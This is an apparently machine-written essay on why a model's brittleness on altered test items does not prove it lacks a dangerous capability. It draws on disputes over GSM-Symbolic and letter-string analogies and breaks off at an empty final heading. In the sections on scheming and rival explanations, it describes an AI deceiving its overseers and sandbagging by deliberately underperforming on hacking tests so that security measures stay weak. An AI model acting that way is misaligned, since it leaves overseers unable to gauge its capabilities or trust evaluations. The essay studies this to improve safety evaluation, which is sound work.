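# Why brittleness under perturbation does not establish absence of dangerous capability

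## Perturbation tests and the bounds they can support

Evaluators test language models, which are AI systems that produce text, using a set of questions and an answer key. A high score can be misleading because the model may have seen those questions, or similar ones, in its training data. Evaluators usually check for this with a perturbation test. They change the questions in ways that should not matter, such as new wording or new numbers, or in ways that change the right answer predictably, then rerun the test to see whether the model still succeeds. Each changed question is called an altered item, and brittleness is a marked drop in score on such items.

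*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), mentions a case from psychology. While a boy called Maxi is away, someone moves his chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one. Maxi will look in the blue cupboard because he did not see the move, and a model that answers "blue" seems to keep track of what he believes. If the story is changed so that the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see the chocolate, and the right answer becomes "green".

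Suppose a model answers "blue" both times. People may conclude that the earlier success was shallow, meaning that the model matched a famous story and did not follow who could see what. They may also conclude that the model cannot work out what other people believe. A handful of well-made altered items can support the first conclusion, but they are weaker evidence for the second, which covers every way of asking the question, including those nobody tried.

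The difference matters most for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving the people who supervise the model. A developer may then make an inability claim, citing the failure as evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and so nobody needs to guard against it.

### Performance, capability and elicitation

Performance is what a model achieved in a particular test set-up. Capability, in the sense that matters for safety, is what it can achieve with the best prompting, tools and training that a relevant actor could apply. Elicitation is the effort to bring performance up to capability. It can be as simple as rewording a prompt or allowing repeated attempts. It can also involve scaffolding (software that gives the model tools or memory, or splits the task into steps) or fine-tuning (further training of the finished model on a small set of examples).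 All of this assumes that the model is not sandbagging (concealing its true capability by underperforming on the test).

A failure therefore means little until one knows how hard the tester tried to elicit the capability. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Their audit of published evaluations suggests that readers rarely learn enough to judge that effort. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclose whether reasoning mode was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so their figures don't show how many of the reported failures would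 have disappeared with a better model or better settings.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays above a baseline and holds up under minor rewording. By that definition, a brittle model lacks the capability. The definition may suit someone choosing a model for a product, but it suits safety decisions poorly, because a criminal who wants working attack code needs only one prompt that works. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through further training, but brittleness alone does not show whether a capability is latent or absent.

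### What success bounds and what failure leaves open

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but failing one does not set an upper bound. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance, and more training, new scaffolding or a new way of interacting with the model could turn the failure into a success. The paper cites hacking tests on which the same model did many times better once other researchers built better software around it. Mahran (October 2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "a commonplace of AI evaluation" that tests bound capability only from below.

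A safety decision requires an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Demonstrated capabilities establish the minimum that a developer's security measures must cover, but not how much further those measures should go. Barnett and Thiergart note that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often assume that a model which shows no dangerous capability in evaluations is unlikely to cause harm through that capability. This assumption is justified only if the evaluations came close to eliciting the model's full capability.

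The lower bound also has a limited scope, which perturbation tests are well suited to checking. Barnett and Thiergart write that if a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but it is much less clear how far the result carries over to real tasks. Altered items test the model just outside the set. If the score holds there, the lower bound covers more than it did; if the score collapses, the evaluator should restrict the bound to the original items and conditions. Neither result helps establish an upper bound on the model's capability.

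A little notation makes this exact. Write $a(e)$ for the model's accuracy on a fixed set of altered items under elicitation $e$, where $e$ covers everything the tester controls: the wording of the prompt, the worked examples, the tools, the number of attempts, any fine-tuning. Let $S$ be the few settings that the evaluator tried and $E$ all the settings that a relevant actor could try. Since $S$ is part of $E$,

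$$\min_{e \in S} a(e) \;\le\; \operatorname{mean}_{e \in S} a(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in S} a(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E} a(e).$$

A perturbation study typically reports the mean or the minimum over $S$. Often $S$ holds a single setting, so the mean, minimum and maximum over $S$ coincide. An inability claim asserts that $\max_{e \in E} a(e) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is the accuracy at which the ability becomes dangerous. One setting with $a(e) \ge \tau$ refutes this claim, but any number of settings below $\tau$ can prove it only if the evaluator also assumes that the best setting anyone could find beats the best one tried by at most some amount $\delta$. Under that assumption, $\max_{e \in S} a(e) + \delta$ is an upper bound on $\max_{e \in E} a(e)$. The argument then depends on $\delta$, which cannot be estimated from a drop in accuracy on altered items.

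Suppose a model scored 80% on the original version of a test. A tester writes 100 altered items and runs them under five prompts. The developer has decided that a score of 60% would be dangerous.

| Prompt | Correct out of 100 altered items |
|---|---|
| Bare question, one-word answer | 22 |
| The same question, reworded | 35 |
| Answer in a fixed data format | 31 |
| Request to reason step by step | 44 |
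| Step-by-step reasoning plus three worked examples | 78 |

The mean score is 42, the minimum 22 and the maximum 78. The mean is the relevant figure for someone who wants to rely on this model in a product, or the minimum if customers will phrase their questions however they like. Only the maximum matters for the inability claim, and a score of 78 shows that the claim is false. A tester who stopped after the fourth prompt would have had a mean of 33 and a maximum of 44, and would have placed the model well below the danger line, because nothing in the first four scores indicated that the fifth would be 78.

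The maximum score can overstate or understate what an attacker could achieve. With 100 items, the standard error of a score near 78% is about four percentage points, and picking the highest of several noisy scores favours those that were high by chance, so a careful tester would rerun the best prompt on fresh items. The maximum can also be too low, because an attacker can use more than one prompt. Where failed attempts are easy to recognise, as with code that does not run, the attacker can try all five prompts on each problem and keep whatever works. That could solve anywhere from 78% to 100% of the problems, depending on how much the prompts' successes overlap.

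Real models also compare differently depending on whether they are judged by their mean or maximum performance. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using large numbers of paraphrased instructions. On one benchmark of simple language exercises, models built on LLaMA did about as well as models built on T5 (two families of openly available models) when each had its best instruction, but did worse on average. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. The paper concludes that model developers should look at robustness across phrasings, while someone building a specific application should look at performance with the best instruction. A person planning misuse resembles the application builder.

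### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, drawing on research with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists suspected that the cause was poor motor control, so they devised a test that didn't depend on it. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, apparently surprised because they already knew that unsupported objects fall.

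Firestone's other animal case had the opposite result. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but they may simply have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, this failure was much better evidence that the competence was missing. Firestone describes a similar case in machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on puzzles about simple shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes are the same. Training directly on a task gives a system about as good a chance to succeed as elicitation can, so this failure is stronger evidence of missing competence than a wrong answer to a single prompt would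 be.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction for language models without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Competence in this sense is close to capability as defined above, except that capability refers to conditions that some actor could actually bring about. Either performance or competence can occur without the other, as when a student passes by cheating or a well-prepared student panics and fails. Psychologists who study people apply the distinction to both successes and failures, but Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models apply it "almost exclusively" to discount successes. They suspect that the motive is a respectable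 wish to avoid reading human qualities into machines. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the opposite mistake of taking every failure as proof that the competence is missing.

Reluctance to credit a machine with a dangerous ability is incautious, because it risks declaring a capable system harmless. In cognitive science, where the ability in question is usually not dangerous, the same reluctance counts as caution.

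Recent work still uses "competence" in a stricter sense, and the two senses are easy to confuse. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of statements about what stands in front of or behind what, and presented each problem in two orders. On chains of up to length 128, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 got at least 94.0% right. At length 1,024, GPT-5 got 76.0% right on the original order, but its result stayed the same across the two orders in only 67.0% of pairs. The paper interprets this as reasonably good performance over a bounded range and a failure of its competence condition over the full one. That seems right as a finding about reliability, but it does not show that the model is incapable of solving long chains. In the other third of the pairs, GPT-5 got one version right and the other wrong, although with so few possible answers,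 some of those successes must be lucky guesses.

### Why altered items matter for scheming

An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Scheming would draw on more ordinary abilities. The system would have to model what its overseers know and believe, plan some steps ahead, and recognise what it is and whether it is being tested (situational awareness). Evaluators test for these precursors, hoping they will appear before the dangerous capability and give warning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that precursors reliably appear first, because a third factor could produce a precursor and the dangerous capability at the same time.

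Altered items are a standard validity check in this area because a correct answer to a well-known story about false beliefs has several possible explanations. The model may have tracked the beliefs, seen the story with its solution, or used some surface cue, and changing the story narrows the possibilities. Few other checks are available. In the survey of evidence by van Duijn and colleagues, behavioural tests of whether models represent other minds are extensive, but evidence from inside the models is sparse, and mostly absent for models that act as agents. The argument about precursors therefore depends heavily on test answers.

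Concluding from a drop on altered stories that a model cannot deceive its overseers requires two inferences. The first goes from performance to capability, taking failure on the stories to show that the model does not model other minds. The second assumes that deceiving an overseer requires the same ability the stories test, in the same form. Van Duijn and colleagues reject the first inference in general terms, arguing that failing a test does not prove a capacity is absent, just as passing one does not prove it is present.

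### Five rival explanations of a drop

Sometimes a model fails altered items because it lacks the ability. At least five other things can produce the same drop.

The item may be faulty, because altering a question can make it ambiguous or change the right answer without the tester noticing. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for consistent failure across similar items before inferring a weakness. That is sensible, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that the tester's template copies into every item.

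The test may impose an auxiliary demand, something it requires besides the ability the tester wants to measure. Millière and Rathkopf take an example from Hu and Frank, who tested models' grammar in two ways. In one, they asked models which of two sentences was better English. In the other, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The second method often gave better results, because the first also requires an explicit judgment about grammar. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) quantifies this idea for models that handle images as well as text. It defines "natural capability" as the chance of success on a task as it stands, and "intrinsic capability" as the chance of success once the tester supplies the prerequisites correctly. If intrinsic capability is much higher than natural capability, the trouble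 probably lies in the prerequisites.

Scoring can also understate capability. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) counted missing answers separately from wrong ones. In one set-up, Qwen models attempted mathematics problems under a cap on output length, and only 398 of 450 runs contained an answer to mark. Plain accuracy scoring counts the other 52 as failures at mathematics.

The invented tester with four prompts used weak elicitation. Millière and Rathkopf point out that allowing a model to generate more reasoning text before it answers can turn failure into success on the same problem.

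The last possibility is sandbagging. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, a misaligned system might recognise a test of its hacking ability and deliberately do badly so that the developer leaves security measures weak. More prompts may not help, because the model can hold back under all of them, and then even the maximum over $S$ is misleading. Some researchers propose fine-tuning as a remedy. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might work where humans can supply correct answers to train on, but they see no way to apply it to abilities that no human has.

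Several of these causes can act at once, and a tester cannot tell from the score which of them produced it. To separate them, the tester needs a recovery test, which means rerunning the failed altered items after changing the prompt, the tools, the scoring or the model's weights. The original failure should then count as evidence that the model lacks the ability only to the extent that failure was more likely without the ability than with it.

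## Grade-school mathematics with changed numbers and added clauses

School mathematics is a good first case because three groups have re-examined the same perturbation test and disputed its results. The test is based on GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that require only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them, but some of the problems may have been in their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the problems to measure how much of that accuracy would remain.

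GSM-Symbolic turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates. Each template had blanks for names and numbers, and rules that kept the answers sensible. The paper filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 altered problems, then tested 25 models on them. Most were small open models, but they included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were among the strongest at the time. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step.

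Mirzadeh and colleagues also made sets of altered items that changed more than names and numbers. In one set, they added two clauses to the problem. A question about the price of a 60-minute phone call, for instance, gained a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. In another set, they added a clause that didn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

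| Model (% correct) | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered most models' accuracy by a few points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, with GPT-4o falling from 94.9% to 63.1%.

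Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, so repeating the steps of a similar problem from the training data does not count. A pupil who understands the kiwi problem should still be able to solve it when the kiwis are changed to plums. They hypothesise that the models of the time could not reason in this sense and were reproducing solution steps they had seen. They conclude, a little more cautiously, that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". But they also suggest that worked examples and fine-tuning would not easily fix the problem, which is a claim about elicitation and needs different evidence from a claim about reliability.

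### How much of the smaller drop was chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the drop on new names and numbers against scores on only 100 original problems. With so few problems, luck alone can move a score near 80% by up to about eight points either way. They found the change statistically significant for nearly every model they plotted, but their test treats the original score as exact.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the published scores, allowing for chance variation on both the original and altered items. Tested individually, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered items and one did significantly better. They also pooled the results for one model from each of seven families. The probability of a difference that large by chance was 4.7% when they used the largest model in each family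 and 7.8% when they used the smallest. They call this weak evidence of a real decline.

They also doubted a second finding by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who thought it striking that one model's score differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of 100 altered items. But a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets, so the observed spread is not a sign of fragile reasoning.

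In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner who solves a problem once should solve every renamed version of it, so its success should not look like a series of coin tosses. A model can fall short of this demanding standard of reliability and still solve nearly all the problems.

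Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and reran 20 of the open models. Their method deals with a trap in the design. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, because a model that misreads the story will probably fail most of them. So for each model they fitted a mixed model, an equation that gives every template its own baseline difficulty and then asks whether altered items are harder than that baseline would predict:

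$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + u_t$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $v$ is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one, and $u_t$, the "random effect", is the amount by which template $t$ is easier or harder than average. The dispute is about $\beta_1$. If $e^{\beta_1}$, the odds ratio, is 0.5, altering a problem halves the odds of a right answer. To see how much chance could change the odds ratio, Długosz and colleagues refitted the equation 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed.

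Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. Across 20 tests, some drops can appear significant by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, only the drop for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant. Its score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The results don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the altered items, and the average loss was about five points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, lost 6.9, but only Mathstral's drop was significant. For the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which is compatible with either a severe drop or a clear improvement. With 100 original problems, a test will often miss a true loss of five points. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the standard formula for error bars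 usually understates the uncertainty on small benchmarks, so the usual error bars don't help much either.

If the models' results were independent, 19 or more of 20 would drop by luck only about once in 50,000 tries. They are far from independent, because all the models were tested on the same 100 problems and several are versions of each other. Still, a small real decline in most of these models seems more likely than none.

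The rerun also indicates how much the results depend on details of the set-up. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that Llama-3-8B gained 13.6 points on the altered items, whereas Długosz and colleagues found that it lost 7.6. They suspect that the model files had changed in the meantime, or that they had missed some small feature of the original prompts.

### Larger numbers

Even a real decline may occur because the new problems are harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers close to the old ones, because they wanted to test reasoning and not arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues checked the template printed as the paper's example. The original problem has 62 toys in total, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can never reproduce the original. Using a separate test of simple addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the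 problem's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers nearer the original. That 4.5-point gap is equal to most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test, although a single template is weak evidence about the other 99. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

Długosz and colleagues looked at all the templates and found that the altered questions do contain larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. They then scored the size of each question's numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms, so a question containing 10 and 100 scores 1 + 2 = 3. After they controlled for this score, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

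Two of those four show why the size of the effect matters more than whether it is statistically significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so large numbers may account for a good part of its drop. For Gemma-2B, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49 but still crossed the threshold for significance.

Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence against larger numbers as the explanation for the drop in accuracy. They extracted the calculations that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B wrote out in its answers and found that 98.9% were right on the original test and 98.3% on the altered items. If a problem takes three calculations and any slip spoils the answer, that difference would lower accuracy by less than two points, but this model's accuracy fell by about eight. Larger numbers are therefore a poor explanation for some models' drops, though still a plausible one for others.

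The same question applies to the items with extra clauses, which were harder by design. Ivanova and colleagues point out that more steps mean more chances for error, so scores would fall even if the model had planned every solution correctly. If errors occurred at a constant rate per step, each added clause should remove about the same fraction of successes. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B kept 86% of its successes after the first extra clause but only 61% of the remainder after the second, which looks worse than a constant error rate would produce. But an added clause need not add exactly one step, as Mirzadeh and colleagues note, and o1-preview scored between 92.7% and 95.4% at every length.

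Fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause slightly improved its score on such problems but lowered its score on problems with two. This is some evidence against an easy fix, but the training used the easier problems, so the result doesn't show what training on the harder ones would have done.

### Changing the worked examples

Długosz and colleagues ran what was in effect a recovery test on the eight models with significant drops. They kept the questions but rewrote the eight worked examples and the line introducing them in four ways. One version used simpler wording. Another set out each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked the model to write a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model no longer had to do the arithmetic. One of these two also used the three-part structure.

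For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer statistically significant under any of the four alternatives. It remained significant for phi-2 with both natural-language prompts, for Gemma-2B with the simpler wording, and for Phi-3.5-mini with the plain program, where the p-value was 0.0495 against a threshold of 0.05.

The gap between scores on original and altered items can close because the model does better on the altered items or because it does worse on the originals. With the simpler wording, Phi-3.5-mini scored 73.0% on the originals and 72.8% on the altered items, and the gap closed because its score on the originals fell by 14 points. Llama-3-8B did much worse on both sets with the two natural-language prompts, scoring 21% or below and often returning no answer, so the change in format caused a new failure.

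An inability claim depends on the best prompt and not on the gap, so the last column below gives each model's highest score on the altered items among the results that Długosz and colleagues report:

| Model | Originals, original prompt (%) | Altered items, original prompt (%) | Altered items, best of five prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 66.6 (program) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 (three headings) |
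| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 55.1 (program) |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0 | 22.8 | 40.6 (program) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0 | 27.5 | 44.1 (program) |
| Mathstral | 82.0 | 75.1 | 79.6 (program) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 (program) |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 14.5 (three headings) |

With a better prompt, the first five models in the table did at least as well on the altered items as they had first done on the originals. The clearest case is phi-2, which had the largest drop and the only one that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When a computer did the arithmetic, phi-2 solved two thirds of the altered items. It could evidently turn most of these stories into the right calculations but had trouble carrying them out. Treating 39.7% as its ceiling would have underestimated it by 27 points, a gap closed by changing the prompt and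 adding free software.

The other three models recovered only partly. Gemma-2B scored at most 14.5% on the altered items across the five prompts, and it had also done poorly on the originals. That makes inability a more likely explanation in its case, though five prompts is a small sample.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' hypothesis still has some support from their critics. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the original drop other than patterns learnt from training data, though they cannot rule out an extreme sensitivity to format. With another prompt, both models solved more than 70% of the altered items, so any reliance on memorised patterns did not stop them from solving most of the new problems.

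The study has limits as a general rebuttal. It covers open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and excludes GPT-4o and the other OpenAI models. It also leaves out the problems with irrelevant clauses, where the drops were too large to be due to chance. When Ivanova and colleagues applied their own tests to those problems, every model did significantly worse.

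### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

The dispute over the irrelevant clauses is about whether the test questions are ambiguous. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model trained on human writing could reasonably treat an added detail as relevant. If a question says that five kiwis were small, the person asking may want them left out of the count. On this reading, the models that subtracted the five and answered 185 did the arithmetic correctly but misinterpreted the question.

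This defence suits some of Mirzadeh and colleagues' items better than others. In one, someone buys 10 loaves and 10 muffins, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could fairly wonder why the question makes the comparison depend on it. The defence is weaker for another item, in which Liam buys school supplies at what the question says are current prices. It asks how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, the amount he would have paid last year.

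An informal rerun in March 2026 tried to separate the two kinds of item. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the set with irrelevant clauses, so the testers made their own. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a distracting clause for each of 1,000 altered problems, guided by the three published examples. This produced 945 usable items. The testers then ran GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on these items and saw accuracy drops similar to the original ones.

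Next, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant. It passed only 117 of the 945. In one clause that passed, four of the boys in a story are siblings of some of the girls, which changes no count. In one that failed, a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. That could change his total, so an answer key that doesn't account for it is wrong. On the 117 items that passed, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

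The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the testers used the version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* appeared, so two years of progress can't explain its near-perfect performance on the cleaner, filtered items. A sample of 117 items is too small to rule out a loss of three or four points, but large enough to rule out a loss of 30.

The rerun does not establish that the original items were equally faulty. The testers argue that their unfiltered set must resemble the original because it produced a similar drop, but two quite different sets of questions can produce the same drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not describe how they wrote their clauses, and without the items nobody can say how many would have passed the filter.

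Using one model to choose the questions for testing others is also a problem, because the model may label a clause ambiguous when it has simply misinterpreted it. If models tend to misinterpret the same clauses, the filter will discard the items that would have exposed the weakness, and the models will look robust on the remaining ones. The discarded items give some reason to worry about this. Besides the basketball clause, they include one in which the goods were on sale for €12 each last month. A careful reader would use the current price, as in Liam's case, so this item looks like a fair test of whether the model can ignore an irrelevant number.

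The testers partly guarded against this by having Claude Opus 4.6 judge the items as well. The two judges often disagreed. One kept 12% of the items and the other 36%, and their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero whichever judge selected the items. The finding therefore depends less on one model's judgment, but both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes.

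Giving the questions to careful people without the answer key could settle much of this. If they disagree about what a question asks, the question is faulty and a model's "error" on it means little. The model has a real weakness if it fails to ignore a clause that nearly all of them ignore. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor the testers of 2026 report such a check on the distracting clauses.

Even then, better elicitation might overcome the weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues first gave the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting clause, so that a model had only to follow the method shown. Some models did no better, but others improved a good deal, including some that had been weaker on ordinary problems. They also tried eight examples from other problems in which the correct solution ignored a distracting clause. This made no difference to Llama-3-8B, and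 Phi-3 did slightly worse. For those two small models, the failure is harder to blame on a misunderstanding, since the prompt included eight examples of ignoring such a clause.

Ivanova and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. A person who found the kiwi question odd would probably ask whether the small ones count, and this statement would answer them. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not report trying this remedy.

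## Letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

Phi-2 did much better on the altered mathematics problems when a computer did the arithmetic. Researchers also handed one of the skills needed for the letter puzzles to a computer, but they disagree about whether that skill was part of the ability they were testing.

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and makes the matching change to another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simple way to study how people make analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to 57 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3 beat the students' average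 on most types of puzzle, and Webb and his co-authors concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy.

Websites discuss such puzzles, so GPT-3 may have learnt from similar ones. Critics therefore used counterfactual tasks, an approach Wu and colleagues proposed in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). A counterfactual task changes a condition people take for granted, such as the order of the alphabet. The familiar answer is then wrong, but the same reasoning should still lead to the right one.

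### A worked example

Suppose the first nine letters of a shuffled alphabet are x y l k w b f z t, the next nine are n j r q a h v g m, and the last eight are u o p d i c s e. If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become?

1. Compare the first two strings. The letters q a h stay the same and v becomes m.
2. Measure the change. In this alphabet v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so the last letter moved forward two places.
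3. Apply the rule to the new string. Keep k w b and move f forward two places.
4. Find the new letter. Since f is seventh, the answer needs the ninth letter, t. The result is k w b t.

The analogy consists of comparing the strings and applying the same rule to a new one. The solver must also keep their place in an unfamiliar list to measure the step from v to m and take the same step from f. A solver who finds the rule but miscounts by one will answer k w b z, and one who finds it but slips back into the ordinary alphabet will answer k w b h. Both answers are marked wrong, as is an answer from a solver who saw no pattern.

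### The drop in accuracy

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) used this alphabet and also widened the steps from one letter to two. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 roughly kept its original accuracy on the other two types, which involved deleting a repeated letter or putting letters back in order. Hodel and West point out that a solver can do both without producing any letter that isn't already in the string.

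Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the number of letters out of place from two to 20 and added alphabets made of symbols. Across all alphabets, including the ordinary one, 136 people averaged 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did worse on the unfamiliar ones. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that GPT models still lacked the abstract reasoning needed for human-like intelligence.

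Hodel and West were more cautious. They attributed GPT-3's success on the ordinary alphabet to its training data, but warned that a comparison with people cannot settle whether a model can reason. Adults would probably beat children at these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy.

The human scores show that people can make sense of the altered items, so the drop is unlikely to come from faulty questions, a possibility that the mathematics dispute left open. But people can easily find the letter two places ahead in a printed list, so their scores would not reveal a difficulty that only the models have.

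Both teams checked whether the models could handle a new alphabet. Hodel and West used a low threshold. They counted GPT-3 as able to process the changes because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one type of puzzle when they made only one change to the alphabet or prompt. Lewis and Mitchell asked for the letter before or after a given one, and GPT-4 was nearly always right.

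### Letting GPT-4 run code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in a preprint, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They suspected that the models could find the analogies but could not count reliably along a list. To test this, they gave 120 problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, and 600 to GPT-4 without this ability. They also tested 99 people on puzzles with one-letter steps and 97 others on puzzles with two-letter steps.

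GPT-4 without code did much worse than the people. With code, it did about as well as they did (P = 0.496). If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. This doesn't prove they were equal, though. GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right (58%), and with so few problems its true accuracy could easily be nine points higher or lower. In the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report P = 0.92 for the comparison, which doesn't prove equality either.

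Nobody told the model to use code or mentioned that positions mattered. Webb and colleagues write that it used code only to convert letters into positions, but in their printed example, the puzzle worked above, it also used code to apply the rule. The model ran a program to find the positions, then worked out the rule itself and stated it in words. It then wrote a second program that moved f forward two places and put the answer together.

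The preprint's error counts show where code helped:

| Type of puzzle | Correct out of 10, one-letter steps | Correct out of 10, two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that breaks the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

The score of 1 out of 10 is some of the best evidence that counting was the obstacle. GPT-4 used code to measure the step only on the problem it got right. On the other nine, it wrongly assumed the step was one letter. The prompt and settings were the same throughout, but ten problems is a very small sample.

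The model could look up any position it needed, so counting does not explain the zeros. In 16 of those 20 failures, it had followed another rule that also fitted the example. Webb and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the shuffled alphabet's order, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and gives h a q r j. A solver who chose that rule has made a valid but less abstract analogy, which the answer key marks wrong.

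### Other differences between the conditions

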